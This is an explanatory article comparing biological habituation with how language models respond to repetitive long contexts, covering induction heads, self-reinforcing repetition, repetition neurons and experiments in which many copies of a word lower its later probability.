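# Habituation in language models: repetitive long contexts and the reliability of agents

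## What habituation is and what it could mean for a language model

Habituation is a decline in response to a repeated stimulus, where the decline is not due to sensory adaptation or motor fatigue. A cat that hears a bell turns its head toward the sound. As the bell keeps ringing, the cat turns less often and less far, and may eventually stop turning. If a mouse runs past and the bell then rings again, the cat may turn toward it again. *Habituation and Sensitization in Vertebrates*, an encyclopedia article by Michael Davis and M. David Egger, gives this example.

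Psychologists consider habituation one of the simplest forms of learning. Experimenters have recorded it in mammals, flies and sea slugs, in the single-celled organism *Stentor*, and in an electronic circuit with a capacitor and a diode. The usual explanation for why animals habituate is that most of what they sense does not matter, so an animal that stops reacting to harmless, recurring events has more attention and energy for everything else.

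Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and software agents, sometimes process very repetitive text, such as server logs, the results of a check that runs every minute, or thousands of records that differ only in a date and a number. Their behaviour may drift as they do so. Whether this drift counts as habituation depends on how the term is defined, and researchers who study habituation in animals define it strictly.

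### The ten characteristics

In an influential 1966 review, Thompson and Spencer listed nine features of habituation that recur across many organisms. The list gave researchers a working definition against which to test their own animals. In August 2007 a group who studied habituation in a wide range of species met to revise it. Rankin, in *Habituation revisited* (2009), reported the outcome with the other participants: substantial changes to only a few features, and a tenth on long-term habituation. Lloyd, Medina and colleagues (2014), in *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, reproduce the revised list. Shortened, it runs:

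1. Repeated stimulation progressively lowers the response to an asymptote, a level at which it stops falling.
2. The response returns, at least partly, after a time without the stimulus (spontaneous recovery).
3. Over several series of stimulation and recovery, the decline becomes faster or deeper (potentiation of habituation).
4. More frequent stimulation brings a faster or deeper decline, and also a faster recovery.
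5. Weaker stimuli bring a faster or deeper decline. Very intense ones may bring none.
6. Stimulation can go on having effects after the response has reached its asymptote, for instance by delaying recovery.
7. The decline shows some stimulus specificity.
8. A different stimulus brings back the response to the original one (dishabituation).
9. The dishabituating stimulus loses this power with repetition.
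10. Some effects last for hours, days or weeks.

Only the first two are necessary, according to Smart, Shvartsman and Mönnigmann (2026) in *Dynamical principles of habituation across substrates and scales*, a review of the mathematics. The other eight occur in only some habituating systems. The review states the two necessary conditions as inequalities. Let y[k] be the peak response to presentation k of a stimulus that arrives at regular intervals. Decline means that y[k+1] ≤ y[k] for every k, with strict drops at the start. Recovery means that y[k+m+1] > y[k] after some number m of intervals without the stimulus.

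The response usually declines along a negative exponential, with large drops over the first few presentations and smaller ones later, and it may level off above zero. Recovery distinguishes habituation from damage, since a response lost to a cut nerve does not return with rest. The third characteristic is that some effect of earlier sessions can persist even when the response seems to have recovered. For example, an animal that works for a reward in daily sessions should slow down sooner on the fifth day than on the first, even if it starts each day responding well.

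The effects of stimulus frequency and intensity depend on when the experimenter measures them. During a series, responses decline most steeply when the stimuli are weak and closely spaced. But when Davis and Wagner (1968) exposed animals to strong or weak tones and then tested all of them at one intensity, the animals that had heard the strong tones had habituated more. Davis (1970) found a similar reversal when he tested rats at the same interval, with a larger decrease in those that had heard widely spaced stimuli. Responses during a series reflect both a lasting change and the immediate effect of the previous stimulus, and only testing all the animals under the same conditions afterwards separates the two.

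Stimulus specificity means that the response declines to the repeated stimulus, but the decline mostly does not extend to different ones. The 1966 list described the same feature as generalization, in which a response that has declined to one tone is also lower to similar tones. How similar the stimuli must be for the decline to carry over matters for near-identical inputs, such as records that share almost all their text and differ in a few fields. A record with one alarming field could count as a new stimulus or as another copy of the old one.

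Dishabituation is easy to confuse with specificity. The cat shows specificity if it turns toward the mouse, and dishabituation if it turns toward the bell again after the mouse has gone.

### Fatigue, sensory adaptation and sensitization

A cat would also turn less toward the bell if its neck muscles were tired or its ears had stopped registering the sound, but it would not have learned anything in either case. Davis and Egger describe how experimenters rule out both explanations. Electrical recordings at the first synapse of the auditory pathway show the same activity as before, so the sound is still getting in. A different stimulus that normally evokes a turn of the same size still evokes it in full, so the muscles still work. The change must therefore occur somewhere between that first synapse and the muscles, and it must be specific to the repeated stimulus.

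The same logic applies to other rival explanations, since a decline in responding by itself does little to distinguish them from habituation. A thirsty rat that presses a lever for water slows down over a session, and the obvious explanation is that it has drunk enough. Lloyd and colleagues point out that rats also slow down when the reward is only a light coming on, which can't satiate them. For food and water, they recommend testing for specificity and dishabituation, because satiation predicts neither.

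Sensitization is the opposite of habituation: the response grows with stimulation. Groves and Thompson (1970) proposed in their dual-process theory that a stimulus can trigger both processes at once, and that the observed response is their net effect. A strong stimulus may produce enough sensitization to mask habituation. Because sensitization may fade sooner, a later session can reveal the hidden decline. A steady response can therefore conceal habituation, and dishabituation may itself be brief sensitization added to habituation that is still present.

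Theories differ on what the underlying process is. In Sokolov's theory, which has been particularly influential in work on humans, the brain builds a model of the recurring stimulus, compares each new input with that model, and suppresses the response when the two match. Wagner's theory adds a role for the surroundings, which psychologists call the context. Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021), in *Context-Specific Habituation*, illustrate it with a person who sleeps soundly beside a ticking clock but lies awake listening to it when they take it to the sofa for a night. For a language model, "context" instead means all the text the model can read when it produces its next output, including its own earlier outputs.

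### Stanley's equation and the minimal structure

In 1976 Stanley proposed an equation for a synapse that habituates:

τ dy/dt = α(y0 − y) − S

Here y is the efficacy of the synapse, or how strongly it passes on a signal, and y0 is its efficacy before habituation. S is the current strength of the stimulus. The term −S lowers the efficacy for as long as the stimulus lasts. The term α(y0 − y) raises it again, more strongly the further y has fallen, and the constant α sets the strength of this recovery. A larger value of the constant τ makes both decline and recovery slower.

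Under a constant stimulus the two terms balance at y = y0 − S/α. The efficacy approaches this floor exponentially, its distance from the floor shrinking in proportion to e^(−αt/τ), and when S drops to zero it climbs back toward y0 at the same rate. Marsland, Nehmzow and Shapiro, in *Detecting Novel Features of an Environment Using Habituation*, a robotics paper from 2000, set y0 = 1, S = 1 and α = 1.05, which puts the floor at 1 − 1/1.05, or 0.0476. (The caption of one graph in the paper has the effect of τ the wrong way round.)

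Their robot followed corridor walls while a network matched its sonar readings to the closest of 100 artificial neurons. Each neuron had its own habituating synapse, so readings produced weaker output as they became familiar. The total output above resting level over a ten-metre run fell from 9.17 on the first run to 0.30 on the sixth. After the experimenters opened a door, the total rose to 1.44 on the next run, with a burst at the doorway and no novelty detected elsewhere in the corridor. The robot showed stimulus specificity because different kinds of reading had separate synapses. It did not show spontaneous recovery, because the experimenters had left out forgetting, so its filter met only the first of the two necessary conditions.

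The equation also has no long-term memory, so it cannot reproduce the faster decline that animals show when a series is repeated. A stronger S gives a lower floor, which agrees with what Davis and Wagner found when they tested all their animals at one intensity, although it seems to contradict the fifth characteristic.

Smart and colleagues ask what the least machinery is that yields decline and recovery. A linear system cannot do it. In such a system the response to a second bell equals the response to that bell alone plus whatever lingers from the first, and if responses can't be negative, the sum can't be smaller than the response to one bell. One fading memory and one nonlinear readout are enough:

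dx/dt = βu − αx and y = u/(1 + x^N)

Here u is the input, y is the response, and x is a memory that builds up with stimulation and decays during rest. The constants β and α set how fast it builds up and decays, and N sets how sharply the response falls as x increases. As x grows, the response falls from nearly the full input to a small fraction of it.

Stanley's equation contains the same memory. If x is the efficacy lost so far, y0 − y, the equation becomes τ dx/dt = S − αx. Multiplying the incoming stimulus by the remaining efficacy gives the nonlinearity as well. Other characteristics of habituation require additional parts. Specificity requires a separate memory for each stimulus, and dishabituation requires a second input that drains the memory. Faster recovery after frequent stimulation requires two memories with different timescales in series.

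### How a language model computes its next word

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, a vector, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Most current models are transformers, whose characteristic component is attention. For the token at the current position, an attention head computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector from every token up to that point. The better the match, the larger the weight that token receives. In the notation of *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026), somewhat simplified, the head's result is

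a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₜvₜ, with aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

where q is the query, kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value vectors of token i, and d is the length of the key vectors. The weights aᵢ are positive and sum to one, so attention takes a weighted average of the values.

Attention takes a weighted average of its inputs, and an average behaves differently from a sum when inputs repeat. Suppose that one record matches a query and that the rest of the context has ten times that record's weight before normalization. The record gets 1/11 of the attention, about 9%. With ten identical copies against the same background, the copies together get 50%, but each gets only 5%. In a real model, the copies' representations would also differ, because each later copy has attended to the earlier ones. The arithmetic of attention alone therefore doesn't determine whether repetition weakens or strengthens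 a response.

Each layer adds its result to a running vector, the residual stream. After the last layer, the model rescales that vector and converts it into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes. A program then samples a token from these probabilities or takes the most probable one, appends it to the context, and runs the model again.

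A language model's weights, the numbers set in training, normally stay fixed while the model is in use. The model can pick up a pattern from examples in its context, but the pattern is then in the text, not in the weights. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, contrasts this with test-time training, in which some weights change during use. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) describes a way to measure the difference. A frozen model answers questions with a whole document in view, then with only the end of it. In a third run, some weights update as the model goes through the whole document, and the model then answers with only the end in view. Any advantage of the third run over the second must come from the changed weights.

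### No clock, and no state outside the context

A standard transformer has nothing that corresponds to x in the equations, which increases under stimulation and decays without it. *LiveMem* (2026) describes a fixed-weight attention model as only a probability distribution over outputs given the context. Such models store key and value vectors to avoid recomputing them, but these vectors follow from the context and add no information to it. Text that drops out of the context has no further influence unless another system puts it back.

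When the cat hears the fiftieth bell, it therefore retains only the change that the first forty-nine made in its nervous system, whereas a model at the fiftieth record still has all fifty in its context. Nothing in the model has tired, so literal fatigue cannot be the explanation. Other causes are possible, above all the length of the context. Experiments therefore need a separate control condition, with a context of equal length but varied content.

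Smart and colleagues end their survey of fading memory with the transformer, which is designed so that its dependence on context does not decay with distance. Recurrent and state-space models instead carry a compact state from token to token. Some recent systems combine such layers with attention, so they contain something much closer to x. But a pure transformer could still behave as if it habituated. Its output is a nonlinear function of everything in its context, and training could have produced a function that responds less to an item when many copies of it are recent, and more when those copies are far back. Experiments are needed to find out whether training did produce such a function.

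Spontaneous recovery fits language models worst, because it happens over time and a model has no clock. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) note in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* that a model performs no computation between messages. It can estimate durations only from the text it receives. They gave six models 300 pairs of chatbot replies and asked which reply in each pair took longer to generate. The models chose correctly in 67% to 92% of cases, mostly by judging length. When misleading timestamps and accurate token counts were added to the text, the weakest model fell to 13%, while the best reasoning model scored 99%.

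In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) collected human judgements on whether an agent should check something again or rely on an earlier result, given how much time had passed. Without timestamps, the models tested agreed with the human judgements about as often as chance (50%). With timestamps, none scored above 65%.

In *ChronoState*, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to receive the elapsed seconds through a channel separate from the text. The model then chose the right action 93% of the time, compared with 55% without the channel, and it followed wrong times when the experimenters supplied them. Written timestamps, with suitable training, did better, at 99%. An hour's pause doesn't change a model's next-token probabilities unless someone supplies the elapsed time.

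A test of recovery therefore needs a substitute for rest, and each candidate has a flaw. Deleting the repeated records necessarily restores the original response, because the model has nothing left to habituate to. Inserting unrelated text separates the repeated records from the next test, but it also introduces a different stimulus, which makes recovery hard to distinguish from dishabituation. A model with fixed weights cannot show long-term habituation over days unless an external memory carries the earlier records forward.

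### Three things that could decline

Even in animals, one stimulus can produce several responses that change differently with repetition. An electrical pulse to the facial nerve makes a person blink in two stages, the first after about ten milliseconds and the second after 25 to 40. As the pulse is repeated, the early component grows (sensitization) and the late one shrinks (habituation). Pain research also measures more than one kind of response. *Habituation to pain* (van der Miesen, Joosten and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 63 articles that had measured habituation through people's own ratings, electrical recordings from the scalp (EEG) or brain scans (fMRI). Few of the short-term fMRI studies had also asked for ratings, and how the brain measures relate to people's reports remains poorly understood.

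In a language model, the corresponding levels are internal activations, output probabilities and task performance. Activations are the vectors inside the network, such as an attention head's contribution to the residual stream. They can shrink without any visible effect. For example, the model rescales the last vector to a standard size before computing the probabilities, so if repetition only halved that vector, the probabilities would stay practically the same.

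*When More Becomes Less* (2026) reports repetition experiments at the level of output probabilities. At this level, whether the response rises or falls depends on which quantity is measured. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability, so if repetition makes the next copy of a record easier to predict, its probability goes up and its surprisal goes down. This is a decline much like the one in Sokolov's theory if surprisal is taken as the response, but sensitization if the probability of a copy is. The probability that the model flags a record as a fault is a third quantity, and it may not change with either of these.

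Task performance is an even coarser measure, because it depends on the model's choices and not on the probabilities behind them. A model can give the same output with quite different confidence, as *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) reports for models that repeat themselves. Suppose a model must label each log entry "alert" or "fine", and a program accepts the more probable label. Over several hundred entries, the probability of "alert" for one kind of fault might fall from 0.90 to 0.60, and every such fault would still raise an alert. If the probability fell further to 0.45, none of them would. A model may also separate faults from routine entries as well as before but miss more of them because it now requires more evidence before it reports one. This possibility is familiar from studies of the human vigilance decrement, the fall in detection over a long watch.

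## Why repetition usually strengthens a model's next prediction

When text repeats in a language model's context, the model usually gives each new copy a higher probability than the one before. This is in-context copying, the tendency to continue a pattern already in the context. It is the opposite of habituation, so anyone who claims that a model's response declines with repetition must first account for it.

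### How an induction head copies

The simplest copying mechanism is the induction head. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) define it as an attention head that attends to tokens that came right after earlier occurrences of the current token (prefix matching) and raises the probability of the tokens it attends to (copying). They test for both properties by repeating a random sequence of tokens, because a model can predict the later copies only from the first.

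Suppose that a log contains the line "backup finished status ok" twice, and that a third copy has begun and reached "status". If each word is one token, two attention heads in different layers complete the line:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the next position. The vector at each "ok" then also carries the information that "status" came just before it.
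2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query from the current "status". The query matches the keys of positions that come right after an earlier "status", so most of the head's attention goes to the two earlier "ok"s.
3. The head adds what it has read at those positions to the residual stream, and the probability of "ok" goes up.

The same two heads would complete a line of nonsense words, because the procedure doesn't depend on what the tokens are. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, reports that this pair of heads is enough to produce the behaviour in a two-layer model. Larger models use more complicated mechanisms, but they still retrieve tokens by matching repeated stretches of text.

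Olsson and colleagues had strong causal evidence only for small models. Crosbie and Shutova (2024) tested larger, widely used models in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, removing the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores. The models became much worse at picking up a task from examples in the context, while removing the same number of random heads did far less damage. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) found 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters.

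Copying depends on feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately, as well as on attention. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports strong induction heads in all eight small open models tested. Removing either the top head or the feed-forward block in the same layer reduced copying. In the smallest model, removing the block had the larger effect.

### Why more copies have a larger effect

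D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, worked out what an induction circuit computes when several earlier passages resemble the current one. They studied small transformers on artificial sequences in which each token depends on the k tokens before it. Somewhat simplified, the circuit gives the next token m the probability

P(m) = (c/V + W(m)) / (c + W)

Every earlier position in the context has a weight of e^(βj), where j is how many of the k tokens before it match the k most recent tokens, and β sets how strongly a match counts. W(m) is the total weight of the positions that hold the token m, and W is the total weight of all positions. V is the vocabulary size, and c is a constant that comes from a special token at the start of the sequence.

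Each copy of the log line adds the same amount to W(ok) and to W, so the probability of "ok" rises toward 100% in smaller and smaller steps. If each copy has a tenth of the combined weight of everything except the copies, as in the earlier example of ten identical records, a hundred copies give "ok" a probability of 91%. The copies' shares of attention add up because they all contain the same continuation.

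Partial matches also count, which matters when inputs are nearly identical. Suppose the context holds a hundred records reading "disk normal", each labeled "ignore", and one reading "disk full", labeled "alert". When another "disk full" arrives and k = 2, the single exact match competes with a hundred records that share the word "disk". If we leave out the constant and the positions where neither word matches, the formula gives "alert" a probability of e^β/(e^β + 100), which is 7% for β = 2 and 60% for β = 5. Many routine records could therefore outweigh the one relevant precedent even when no information has been lost from the context. These numbers only illustrate the formula, which D'Angelo and colleagues tested on artificial sequences, not on logs.

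Models can also copy meaning without copying the exact words. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguish heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy the meaning of whole words. When they switched off 32 of the token-copying heads in Llama-2-7b, the model paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have reproduced exactly. Records with the same meaning but different wording might therefore also reinforce one another, although the experiment did not test this.

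### Self-reinforcement of repeated sentences

Xu, Liu and colleagues made the classic measurement of this effect in *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022), before most of this work on circuits. They wanted to know why language models so often get stuck on one sentence. Consecutive repeated sentences are rare in human writing, at about 0.02% in the Wikipedia articles used in the study. They trained a 750-million-parameter transformer on these articles, gave it sentences repeated 100 times, and recorded the probability of every token in every copy. They tested 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random words.

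After one earlier copy, more than 90% of the tokens were more probable than they had been the first time. The average probability kept rising with the number of copies until it levelled off. Xu and colleagues call this the self-reinforcement effect. It appeared even for the random strings, but the probability of sentences that were likely to begin with rose faster and levelled off after a few copies. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, tends to fall into loops because it produces probable sentences, and these reinforce themselves most.

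The curve looks like a habituation curve turned upside down, rising until it levels off. Xu and colleagues then fine-tuned their model to lower its probabilities instead, using artificially repeated sentences and a penalty that was smallest when each token's probability was a set fraction of its probability in the previous copy. If a model meets this target exactly, its probabilities decline geometrically with repetition, much like the negative exponential decline in a habituating animal's response. When the training examples were at most 150 tokens long, the probabilities began to climb again in longer inputs. A transformer can evidently learn to respond less to repeated text, but ordinary training on human writing seems to teach it to respond more.

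More recent models show the same rise. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) repeated the sentence "The cemetery is designed to be a peaceful place" and found that the probabilities of its tokens quickly approached their maximum. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) extends the result to models that listen and talk at the same time. The researchers inserted the word "purple", which had not come up in the conversation, and counted how often the model said it over the next 20 seconds. Both models tested said it more often when it had been inserted more times. When the models fell into loops without inserted words, they mostly repeated short, common words such as "of", "yeah" and "okay". The researchers tracked the word that came to dominate each loop in one of the models and found that its frequency had begun to rise before the loop started.

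### Repetition neurons and opposing heads

Some neurons also respond more strongly as repetition continues. In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) looked for them in the feed-forward blocks of four models. They collected 1,000 texts from each model in which the model had started to repeat itself. They defined the onset of repetition as the point where the repeated stretch appears for the second time, and compared each neuron's average activation over the 30 tokens before and the 30 tokens after the onset. They called the neurons with the largest increase repetition neurons.

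Only a small number of the almost 295,000 neurons in Gemma-2B became markedly more active, and the activation of the top four kept rising as the text continued to repeat. The last layer held the most repetition neurons in every model, and the middle layers held a second cluster. The method selects neurons whose activation rises, so it cannot detect whether others become less active with repetition.

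Hiraoka and Inui then set the activations of the repetition neurons to zero from the onset of repetition in 100 new texts per model. The number of texts that still repeated fell by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings. When they instead added 1.0 to each neuron's activation in texts without repetition, more of the texts became repetitive. In one example, the model finished its sentence and then began to copy passages from before the intervention. Activating random neurons also made many texts repetitive, though fewer, so some of the effect probably comes from disturbing the network, regardless of which neurons are changed.

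Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, examined how repetition neurons relate to induction heads. They gave Llama-3.1-8B ten labelled examples and asked it to classify strings as patterned, like "XHXH", or unpatterned, like "ZEWF". Across five such tasks, removing the top 3% of induction heads lowered the share of patterned strings that the model labelled correctly by 53 to 77 percentage points. Removing 250 repetition neurons from the last fifth of the layers lowered that share by 38 to 68 points. With both removed, the model labelled almost none of the patterned strings correctly in three of the tasks.

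Doan and colleagues conclude that the heads detect the repetition and then activate the neurons, which drive the copying. But the model usually became better at labelling unpatterned strings, so part of the change may be a general shift toward the other label. Removing 250 repetition neurons from the middle layers lowered scores by at most seven points and still reduced repetitive output. So the ability to use a pattern in the context is at least partly separable from the tendency to repeat it endlessly.

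Other components may work against repetition. *Repetitions are not all alike* compared cycles that arose spontaneously after an ordinary opening with cycles that the experimenters induced by presenting a passage twice. With greedy decoding, 82% of 16,000 openings led to a spontaneous cycle. The probability of continuing the cycle increased in both conditions. The experimenters also estimated whether each attention head's output favoured the token that continued the cycle or the most probable alternative. In the induced cycles, a few heads favoured the alternative, and their number and strength grew with each cycle. The contribution of one head that took part in both conditions peaked around the second cycle and then shrank, while the probability of a further repeat stayed high or kept rising.

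The result resembles the dual-process theory of Groves and Thompson. It also shows that an internal response can decline while the output grows. But the estimates describe which token a head's output favours, not what would happen if the head were missing. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a theory that would explain why the opposition fails. Under this theory, induction heads contribute so much to the output in a loop that other heads' contributions hardly matter.

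### Dose effects in small models

*Repetition Without Exclusivity* (Cacioli, 2026) looks more closely at what happens over the first few repetitions, using 45 small models trained on about four million words of speech to children. Cacioli trained models of three sizes, from 2.9 to 33.5 million parameters, for three different durations, with five random starting points for each combination of size and duration.

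Children tend to assume that a new word refers to an object that doesn't have a name yet. Cacioli tested for a comparable bias in language models, which should make them less likely to name the same object twice. A typical prompt was "there is a cup and a book. that is a cup. this is a", and Cacioli measured how the middle sentence changed the probability of "cup" as the next word. The probability rose in 85% to 100% of cases in each of the nine groups, an effect of earlier exposure that psychologists call priming. The average increase in log-probability ranged from 0.58 to 1.49, or a factor of 1.8 to 4.4 in probability.

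Cacioli also varied how many times the naming sentence appeared, up to three. The named object's advantage over the other one grew with the number of repetitions in all nine groups. In the largest models with the longest training, however, it grew at every step in only 12 of 25 cases, and most of the exceptions came at the second and third repetition. Cacioli suggests that these models had learned how adults talk to children. Adults often repeat a noun, and the nouns in the test recurred within three sentences 36% of the time. But adults eventually change the subject, so a good model should expect each additional repetition a little less.

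Models that predicted ordinary speech better showed weaker priming. The average effect of one naming sentence was 1.14 in the smallest models with the shortest training and 0.58 in the largest with the longest. The effect never changed sign, and the fitted trend did not suggest that it soon would. However, each repetition increased the named object's advantage more in the best group of models (by an average of 1.07) than in the weakest (0.58). Better models may therefore react less to a first mention without reacting less to a long series. Three repetitions and 33.5 million parameters are too few to predict how a large model will respond to hundreds of log lines.

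### People and models on the same repeated text

People also get better at predicting text they have seen before, but they improve more slowly than language models. *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text* (Vaidya, Turek and Huth, 2023) tested 100 people on five passages from spoken stories, shown one word at a time. The passages were 52 to 107 words long, and each appeared two to four times in a row. About every 13 words, the participants saw the previous ten words and guessed the next one. GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, made predictions for the same text.

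The participants' accuracy improved modestly with each presentation, while GPT-2's was nearly perfect once its context contained one earlier copy of the passage. In one passage, the model's accuracy on individual words correlated strongly with the participants' at the first presentation (0.87), but weakly when there was an earlier copy to rely on (0.24 at the second presentation and 0.05 at the third).

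Vaidya and colleagues traced the difference to attention heads that behaved like induction heads, starting in the sixth of the model's twelve layers. They then tried to make the model's memory more like a person's, which fades with time roughly as a power law. To the attention score of a word k positions back, they added a bias of

α · k^(−exp(β))

Each head in the layer had its own α and β, which the researchers fitted to people's guesses on one passage and tested on the other four. A positive α favours recent words, and β sets how quickly this advantage fades with distance.

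Adding this bias to the sixth layer raised the correlation with people's accuracy by 0.2 on later presentations and lowered it by only 0.03 on the first. It also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by more than 40% on stories without repetition. The ninth layer gave a better trade-off, with the largest gain in similarity to people and a rise in perplexity of about 15%. The bias had some effect even in layers before the induction heads, so these heads may not be the only mechanism.

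Later work supports the contrast but does not support the remedy in general. *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times* (2024) reports that when people reread a text, a model with the first reading in its context can predict almost every word, so its surprisal is close to zero and no longer predicts how long people spend on each word. *Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers' Fit to Reading Times* (2024) looked at ordinary reading. Adding a preference for recent words only after training mostly made the models less like people, and the improvement in the title came from using it during training as well.

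### Which responses could still habituate

The human results also show that better prediction and habituation can coexist. Someone who can complete a passage at the third reading may well be paying less attention to it. In Sokolov's theory, the response to a repeated stimulus weakens because the prediction was right. In-context copying improves a language model's predictions, but we would need separate evidence that correct predictions also weaken its response.

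At the point where the pattern continues, then, the effect of repetition usually resembles sensitization. It does so only in the direction of the change, because an induction head makes one particular continuation more likely and doesn't make the model more responsive in general. A claim that a model habituates must be about some other response. Measuring at a different position may be enough to change the result, since *When More Becomes Less* reports a decline at a later readout position.

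Another candidate is the model's judgement of each record, but copying could itself produce an apparent decline. A model that has written "ignore" after each of several hundred routine records has created a repeated pattern. If copying makes another "ignore" more likely, it must make "alert" less likely, because the probabilities add up to one. An experimenter who counted only the alerts would see a response that weakens with repetition, even though the cause was a stronger tendency to copy. Removing the model's earlier labels while keeping the records in the context would help to distinguish habituation from copying.

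## When more copies weaken the response

In-context copying makes a repeated word more likely as the next item of the same series. In *When More Becomes Less*, Han-yu Wang used the same repeated block to measure how likely the word was as the next item and in a new sentence that called for it after the series had ended. In the new sentence, additional copies often made the word less likely. Wang did not test whether the weakened response recovers.

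### The same block, read at two positions

Wang wrote a noun N times in a row, with N set to 0, 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 or 30, and recorded the probability that a model then gave to the same noun. In the adjacent probe, the model predicts the word directly after the block. With three copies of "river", the text is "river river river", and the response is the probability of a fourth "river". In the displaced probe, a new sentence begins after the block, as in "river river river. The word I keep thinking about is", and the response is again the probability of "river". Wang also tried four other openings for the new sentence, such as "I want to mention".

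The displaced probe covered 13 openly available models, the largest with 14 billion parameters. Eleven were causal models, which predict the next token from the text before it, as chatbots do. The other two were masked models, which fill a gap and can use the text on both sides of it. The probe used between 182 and 258 common nouns for each model, each a single token for that model.

In the adjacent probe, which Wang ran on three of the models, the probability rose and levelled off by about 20 copies. In the displaced probe, it typically rose over the first few copies and then fell. In Qwen2.5-14B, the noun's average probability fell from 22% after three copies to 6.5% after 30. In ModernBERT-base, a masked model, it fell from 67% to 37% over the same range.

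In line with the early rise, a second copy of a prompt can help in practice, even if a thirtieth does harm. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025), sending the whole prompt twice improved accuracy in 47 of 70 tests and lowered it in none, when the models answered without reasoning first. A causal model processes each part of a prompt using only what came before it, so a second copy lets every part draw on the whole prompt.

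Wang summarized the fall for each word as

drop = (P_max − P₃₀) / P_max

where P_max is the word's highest probability at any N from 1 to 30, and P₃₀ is its probability after 30 copies. The average drop ranged from 0.138 in SmolLM2-1.7B to 0.733 in Qwen2.5-14B, and its confidence interval excluded zero in all 13 models. It also did so for all five openings in every model. Wang then tested four multilingual models on Spanish, Chinese, German and French nouns, with three openings per language, and found a positive drop in all 42 combinations.

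The decline is large and clear in some models but doubtful in others, and these counts make it look more uniform than it is. The drop can't be negative, because P_max can itself be the value at 30 copies. A word whose probability fluctuates as it rises therefore gets a positive drop that no other word can offset. The average curves are a stricter test, since the fluctuations of different words can cancel out. The average curve peaked before 30 copies in 12 of the 13 models with the main opening, and in 30 of the 42 combinations in the other languages. But Qwen2.5-7B's average was still at its highest after 30 copies with all four of the other openings, and SmolLM2-1.7B's was with all five. Phi-3.5-mini has a drop of 0.523, but its average probability peaked at only about 0.1%.

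Size does not predict which models decline most. In the Qwen2.5 family, the drop was 0.329 at 0.5 billion parameters, 0.693 at 1.5 billion, 0.434 at 3 billion, 0.461 at 7 billion and 0.733 at 14 billion. The number of layers may matter more. A very small model with two layers showed almost no decline, while a related one with four layers had a drop of 0.521. Of the two SmolLM2 models, the one with more layers but fewer parameters declined more.

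Instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, made the decline larger. In Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the drop from 0.461 to 0.549 with the main opening, and also raised it with the other four. This matters for agents, which usually run on instruction-tuned models. However, Wang compared only one pair of models, and gave the tuned one bare text instead of its usual chat format.

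### Which part of the text causes the fall

To find the cause, Wang replaced the 30 copies with other text and kept the new sentence the same. The results for Qwen2.5-1.5B were typical of the four models in this test:

| Text before "The word I keep thinking about is" | Probability of the noun | Combined probability of related words |
|---|---|---|
| 30 copies of the noun | 6.2% | 0.3% |
| 3 copies of the noun | 12.1% | 0.5% |
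| Nothing | below 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 30 random nouns | below 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 30 words related to the noun | 1.2% | 15.4% |
| 30 copies of "table" | below 0.1% | 0.1% |

Related words in the context made other related words likely, but had little effect on the probability of the noun itself. Wang concludes that the decline comes from exact repetition of the noun and not from the length of the block. Repetition is a plausible cause, but the experiment can't rule out length, because the noun's probability was already close to zero in blocks that did not contain it and could hardly fall further. The experiment lacks a varied control with three copies of the noun and 27 different words. A probability of 12% for the noun there would mean that the extra copies caused the decline, while 6% would mean that the extra length did.

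A smaller pilot comes closer to this comparison. Its prompt began with a statement that the answer was the noun, followed by a block of up to 30 words and a sentence asking for the answer. When the block consisted of random nouns or copies of "table", the probability did not rise and then fall. When the block repeated the noun, three of the four models still had a positive drop, but only of 0.058 to 0.136. On average, repetition mostly helped. The probability rose from 62% with one copy to 74% with 30 in ModernBERT-large, and from 27% to 62% in OLMo-2-7B. In Qwen2.5-1.5B it fell from 45% with five copies to 41% with 30. Most of the decline evidently disappears when the text makes clear what the word is for.

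Wang tested whether ordinary expectations about conversation could also explain the fall. Someone who has said "river" 30 times and then begins a sentence with "I want to mention" may well be about to mention something else. Some of the test openings called for the repeated word, such as "The word repeated above is", and others called for a different one, such as "Changing the subject, the new word is". If such expectations caused the fall, the second kind should have produced the steepest decline, but it did so in none of the four models. With the first kind, the average curve still peaked before 30 copies in all four, and in OLMo-2-7B these openings produced the largest drop of all (0.661). The answer to "The word repeated above is" is obvious after 30 copies, so this failure is hard to explain as a sensible guess about what comes next.

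Shortening the block can restore some of the probability. Wang found that the probability was 1.6 to 14.1 percentage points higher at the number of copies where each model's average had peaked than at 30 copies. This comparison reuses the original curves, so it adds little independent evidence. Cutting every block to three copies is closer to what a user could do, since a user would not know where the peak was. This clearly helped two models, had no clear effect on a third, and lowered the probability by 1.5 percentage points in OLMo-2-7B, whose peak was at ten copies.

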